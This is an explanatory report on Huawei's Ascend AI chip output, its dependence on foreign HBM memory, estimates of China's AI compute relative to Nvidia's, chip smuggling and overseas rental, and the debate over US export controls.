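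The foreign memory gets through a gap in the December 2024 rule. The rule restricts HBM sold on its own, but whether a packaged chip is restricted generally depends on its processor. Smugglers can therefore ship HBM attached to a weak processor. SemiAnalysis thought in 2025 that it had stopped one such scheme by exposing it, but that there might be others. The Information's report suggests that the trade continued, but gives no volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix said they comply with the rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

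The controls also leave CXMT room to expand. Washington kept the company off the Entity List in 2024, partly because of Japanese lobbying, and it could still buy equipment from abroad. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that CXMT had enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027. The controls do not cover most tools for hybrid bonding, a newer method that joins copper pads directly and allows thinner stacks.

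Huawei is also designing its own memory. TrendForce reported in 2025 that the 950PR would use HBM that Huawei had developed itself, but Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower type found in phones. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM.

In February 2027 Huawei will present a more ambitious design at ISSCC, a leading chip conference. Its 4,096-bit connection is twice as wide as that of standard HBM4, and it uses hybrid bonding to join five layers, according to Faisal's *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (2026). The paper appears in the conference's draft programme of 23 November, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). A conference paper can show that a design works without establishing that it can be mass-produced.

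### Is memory now the tighter limit?

SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that memory had replaced processor dies as the main limit on Ascend production. It calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every die, and only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. It also noted that Beijing had asked Washington in the trade talks to relax the HBM controls, but had not asked for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

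The wafer arithmetic supports this. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Making that many would take about 10,000 wafers a month at the yields above, assuming a fifth of the packages fail, even if SMIC made every die. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below is several times that. Even the 20,000 wafers a month that CSIS reported for early 2025 would be enough if Huawei got half of them.

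SemiAnalysis was wrong to predict that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. It had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models, but half of the 1.5 million Ascends are 950PRs, which don't use HBM. Huawei has avoided part of the shortage by accepting a chip with half the 910C's bandwidth.

The evidence points fairly clearly to memory as Huawei's limit, but small Chinese chip designers may run out of wafers first. In July 2026, fifteen Chinese designers other than Huawei were reportedly competing for SMIC's 7nm capacity, and CSIS's sources said Huawei has enough influence over SMIC to restrict its rivals' share.

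How long the memory shortage lasts depends mostly on CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that by then, the weakness of each Ascend chip will increasingly limit Huawei.

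## How much AI computing power China can make for itself

In March 2025, CSIS quoted Goodrich on how capable DeepSeek's strong team would be with more compute. It is unclear where he first made the remark, but he had argued much the same that February in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment*, an IGCC interview (Goodrich, 2025). He said the export controls had had a "very large impact" on China's chip industry but took time to work, because nobody can control chips that have already left the country. DeepSeek owned 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls began, and for a year afterwards it could legally buy A800s and H800s. He argued that DeepSeek's R1 model would have been slower and harder to train if Washington had closed that gap sooner.

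Goodrich expected the controls to constrain Chinese companies later, once they needed many more chips, and he saw signs that China was struggling to make enough of its own. He also suspected that DeepSeek was already short of chips for inference. DeepSeek stopped accepting new users after R1's release and blamed cyberattacks, but he thought it more likely that the company couldn't serve them all.

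CSIS's reporting supports him on the gap. Nvidia turned A100s into A800s by blowing tiny fuses on finished chips, which slowed their connections. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that these sales were defeating the rule, but it didn't stop them until October 2023. His forecast has also held up. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), that DeepSeek repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently that month.

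In US-China Today's *Q&A with Jimmy Goodrich on DeepSeek and U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), published on 20 March, he said America had an advantage in hardware and infrastructure but hardly any in software. By August, in TBPN Digest's paraphrase, he was arguing that Nvidia could supply millions of H20s and that Chinese manufacturers could not match this in the near term. None of these statements includes a figure for how much China can make.

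### From dies to compute

An accelerator needs both processor dies and memory, so whichever runs out first sets the limit, and packaging then ruins some of the finished units:

accelerators = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per accelerator) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator)

Suppose a company has 2 million good dies and 6 million memory stacks, and each accelerator takes two dies and eight stacks. It has enough dies for 1 million accelerators but enough memory for only 750,000. If the packaging yield is 80 percent, 600,000 of those will work. Analysts usually measure performance against Nvidia's H100. If each accelerator is 0.8 times as fast as an H100, the company has the computing power of 480,000 H100s.

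The calculation is simple, but most of the inputs are secret. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, McGuire tried two sets of assumptions about SMIC. In the first, 30 percent of dies work, 75 percent of packages work, and half of the suitable wafers go to AI chips rather than phones and other products. In the second, those figures are 10, 50 and 25 percent. He considered both sets possible, but the first gives nine times as many accelerators from the same factory.

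### Why estimates for 2025 differ fourfold

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would be able to make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025) quotes him as saying that "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000". He warned Congress not to take comfort from this figure.

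Most outside estimates were far higher. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports a forecast by the bank Mizuho, and TrendForce cites a Wall Street Journal report of planned deliveries. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarises a Bloomberg report that implies a lower number, but that number covers only the 910C.

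| Who made the estimate | Number for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | at most 200,000 | Ascend production capacity |
| Bloomberg's sources | about 300,000 | 910Cs only |
| Mizuho | 700,000 | shipments of 910As, 910Bs and 910Cs |
| Wall Street Journal | more than 800,000 | planned deliveries of 910Bs and 910Cs |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | shipments, including chips with TSMC dies |

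Some of the disagreement is about definitions. SemiAnalysis counts every Ascend that Huawei ships, including those built from the dies it obtained from TSMC. Kessler may have meant only what Chinese factories could produce, though he did not say so. Chips are also easy to confuse with dies. SemiAnalysis's 805,000 accelerators contain about 1.5 million dies, because each 910C has two.

Different definitions do not explain all of the gap between the estimates. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC alone to make enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs, though Huawei would lack the memory to finish many of them. At the yields CSIS's sources reported, making 200,000 910Cs would take fewer than 3,000 of SMIC's wafers a month, a small part of its capacity. That is possible, since SMIC earned more from phone processors, but it looks low. SemiAnalysis's count of 653,000 910Cs is also more than double the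 number Bloomberg's sources implied for the same chip.

Later evidence favours the higher figures. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had produced 800,000 accelerators in 2025. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* estimates that Huawei earned $4.73 billion from AI chips in the fourth quarter of 2025. If each chip sold for $20,000, which is a guess, that would be nearly 240,000 chips. So Huawei probably delivered about 800,000 accelerators in 2025. But they contained so many foreign dies and so much foreign memory that the number is a poor measure of what China could make by itself.

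### The gap in 2026 and 2027

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026: 750,000 950PRs, 320,000 950DTs and 430,000 910Cs. A 950 has about half the computing power of an H100 and a 910C about four-fifths, so together they equal about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but provide less than 4 percent as much computing power, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

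Huawei's compute is also growing more slowly than its chip count, because most of the new chips are weaker than the 910C. By the same conversion, the accelerators SemiAnalysis counted for 2025 are equivalent to about 570,000 H100s. Huawei's chip count has nearly doubled in a year, but its compute has grown by only about half.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of China's accelerator output, which would put the Chinese total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. But this includes chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Without those, Huawei's 2026 output falls to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, 2 percent of Nvidia's, even if all the slower memory in the 950PR is Chinese.

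Some published estimates are even lower. In testimony in June 2026, Feith, who wrote the instruction-set article with Goodrich, cited the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which estimated that Huawei would make 1 to 2 percent as much advanced compute as the United States. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts the figure below 1 percent. Both estimates compare Huawei with American producers as a group rather than with Nvidia alone, and Perry World House counts only Huawei's 750,000 newest chips.

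McGuire's forecast runs to 2027. His median case uses the upper end of public estimates of Huawei's output, and his high case doubles it.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

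Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for 2026 is midway between the two cases. In the high case, Huawei doubles its production every year but still falls further behind Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips improve so much faster. McGuire assumed that all of Huawei's 2027 chips would be 950s. The roadmap he used scheduled the 960, which should be twice as fast, for the fourth quarter of that year. Even if all 4 million chips were 960s, Huawei's share would be only about 4 percent, though it would no longer be falling.

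The gap is narrower for work that depends on memory bandwidth, the quality Goodrich valued in the H20. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 but 3.2 percent as much memory bandwidth. By 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, which is still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

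### Joining many weak chips together

Huawei plans to make up for weak chips with systems far larger than CloudMatrix. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 of its 950 chips. On paper, it can do about 17 times as much arithmetic as a rack of 72 Nvidia B300s, but it uses 114 times as many chips.

Such a system suits some models well. Recent language models often consist of many blocks of parameters called "experts", and each token uses only a few of them. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips gives the model more memory and each chip less work. The messages between chips are tiny, so slow links matter less.

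Other work will run less efficiently, because Huawei can't let all 8,192 chips exchange data at full speed at the same time, as the chips in Nvidia's rack and Huawei's own 384-chip CloudMatrix can. Huawei groups the 8,192 chips into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024, and data travelling between distant chips has to share links that may be congested. Software can keep most of the traffic local, but Huawei's software is immature, and the company has not published the measurements needed to judge the network. McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he analysed the question in government, the working assumption was more generous to China, namely that it could combine its chips without any loss.

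He objects that a cluster uses chips but doesn't increase their supply. All the 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill about 130 SuperPoDs. Even under McGuire's high estimate, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

Weaker chips also use more electricity for the same work. Futurum Group notes that the 910C does fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. If Nvidia is right, a 910C data centre needs more than five times the power of a Rubin data centre to do the same work. China may be able to supply that power, since McGuire concedes that it generates at least as much electricity as the United States.

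China's chip output could still matter if most of it went to one laboratory. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that China needs only enough in one place to match a leading American laboratory. Huawei's 2026 output would be enough for about three data centres the size of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest in operation when McGuire wrote. But the rest of the country would have to go without, including Huawei customers such as state telecom companies and ByteDance.

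### Compute from abroad

Chinese companies have more computing power than Chinese factories supply, because they also buy American chips under licence, smuggle them and rent them abroad. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that even DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue, according to Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025). The H200 has six times the processing power of the H20. Within days David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips, as Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports. China evidently relented to some extent, since Legis1 describes a congressional hearing on 14 July 2026 as the first official confirmation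 that H200s had begun shipping there.

It is unclear how many H200s have arrived. The American rule caps sales, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated the cap at 900,000 chips, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so sales at the cap would provide as much computing power as everything Huawei makes in 2026. McGuire's scenario of 3 million H200s would provide more than three times as much.

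Smuggling may be on a similar scale. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article of 4 December, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Assuming, for illustration, that each chip draws 2 kilowatts with its share of servers and cooling, this is about 750,000 chips, most of them probably stronger than Huawei's.

Public evidence of large-scale smuggling comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records a shipment's next destination and China records where the goods were made, so servers that pass through a third country appear only in China's figures. Some are ordinary servers, which China may buy freely, but those that come through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests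 they contain AI chips. The statistics make large-scale smuggling hard to deny, though the total of 1.5 gigawatts relies on SemiAnalysis's private data.

Nvidia has not supplied a figure. In early December 2026 senators asked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them to China. He gave no number, according to McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

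Renting chips overseas was the easiest route, and it was largely legal until November 2026. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), found that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule requires overseas data centres with Chinese customers to identify their end users, and adds licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. McGuire adds that Chinese companies may no longer rent large quantities of chips they are forbidden to buy.

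The rule had an immediate effect. Nvidia reportedly asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to the Southeast Asian countries on that list, and banks suspended loans for related data centres. But Chinese-owned companies inside the United States can still buy the chips, and Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad.

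Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how much difference this foreign compute makes. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. If Washington stopped smuggling, restricted renting and withdrew the H200 licences, the American lead in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. Since doubling the lead means roughly halving the Chinese total, these figures imply that about half the computing power Chinese companies could use in 2027 depends on American policy and how well Washington enforces it.

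### Do the controls work?

McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, thinks they do, and his best evidence is Huawei's history. In 2019 Huawei designed an AI chip that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world, and TSMC made it. Huawei's 2026 chip, the 950, is about half as fast as one Nvidia released in 2022. Huawei's engineers are presumably as skilled as before, but they have lost access to TSMC, and SMIC cannot buy EUV machines. Epoch AI likewise attributes much of Huawei's weakness to the controls on lithography and memory.

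ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues that the controls backfired. Huawei increased its research spending proportionally more than Alphabet, Apple or Microsoft, and the Chinese state gave it a great deal of money to do without American suppliers. Those suppliers lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. When Washington banned the H20 in 2025, demand for the 910C rose almost immediately. Futurum Group estimates that Huawei's AI chip revenue grew 14-fold in the nine quarters to the end of 2025. Nvidia, which wanted permission to sell, similarly warned the US government that without it in the market Huawei's production and sales "will soar", according to The Wire China.

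Supporters of the controls can reply that Huawei was short of memory, not customers, and that the extra orders from a protected market do not quickly produce more HBM. For the same reason, selling Nvidia chips to China would probably do little to reduce Huawei's output in the next year or two, and would mostly add to China's total compute. ITIF's argument is stronger over a longer period, because revenue from current sales pays for new factories. Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. But ITIF also reports that Huawei foresaw American restrictions as early as 2012 and invested to offset them, so some of this effort would have happened without the later controls.

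Both sides cite Beijing's behaviour as evidence. In September 2025, just after Washington allowed H20 sales again, China told its companies not to buy Nvidia's chips. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) concludes that Beijing wants to protect its own chipmakers and that the American ban had been protecting them. McGuire thinks the refusal was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. The H200 shipments fit his reading somewhat better, though Beijing may be limiting how many its companies buy.

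Critics also doubt that limiting China's computing power will slow its progress in AI. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that Chinese engineers learned to use chips more efficiently because chips were scarce, and that this may have sped up their progress. Goodrich answered in his February interview that American companies can use the same techniques on far more chips.

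Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls on manufacturing and the ban on selling finished chips as one policy. McGuire's evidence from Huawei's history is about the manufacturing controls, while ITIF's point about a protected market is about the sales ban. A government can keep one and drop the other, and for most of 2026 the US government nearly did, allowing H200 sales while withholding EUV machines and HBM. Congress may now tighten the manufacturing controls through the MATCH Act, which would stop ASML from selling its most advanced DUV machines to China. McGuire expects the act to pass by the end of the year.

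Goodrich does not fully agree with either side. In March 2025 he called the controls "both a constraint and a catalyst". He said they had put a large speed bump in front of China's most advanced chipmaking, but had also given China a reason to invest in its own companies, and that over time it would work to close the gaps. He agrees with ITIF about that incentive but not about chip sales. In August he still considered H20 exports a security risk, according to TBPN Digest. He thinks the controls only delay China, and that the United States should use the time to invest in its own research and industry.

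He did not say how much time, and the answer could vary widely. In Rhodium Group's scenario of strict enforcement, the United States has 17 times as much compute as China in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, and five times as much if it grows fast.
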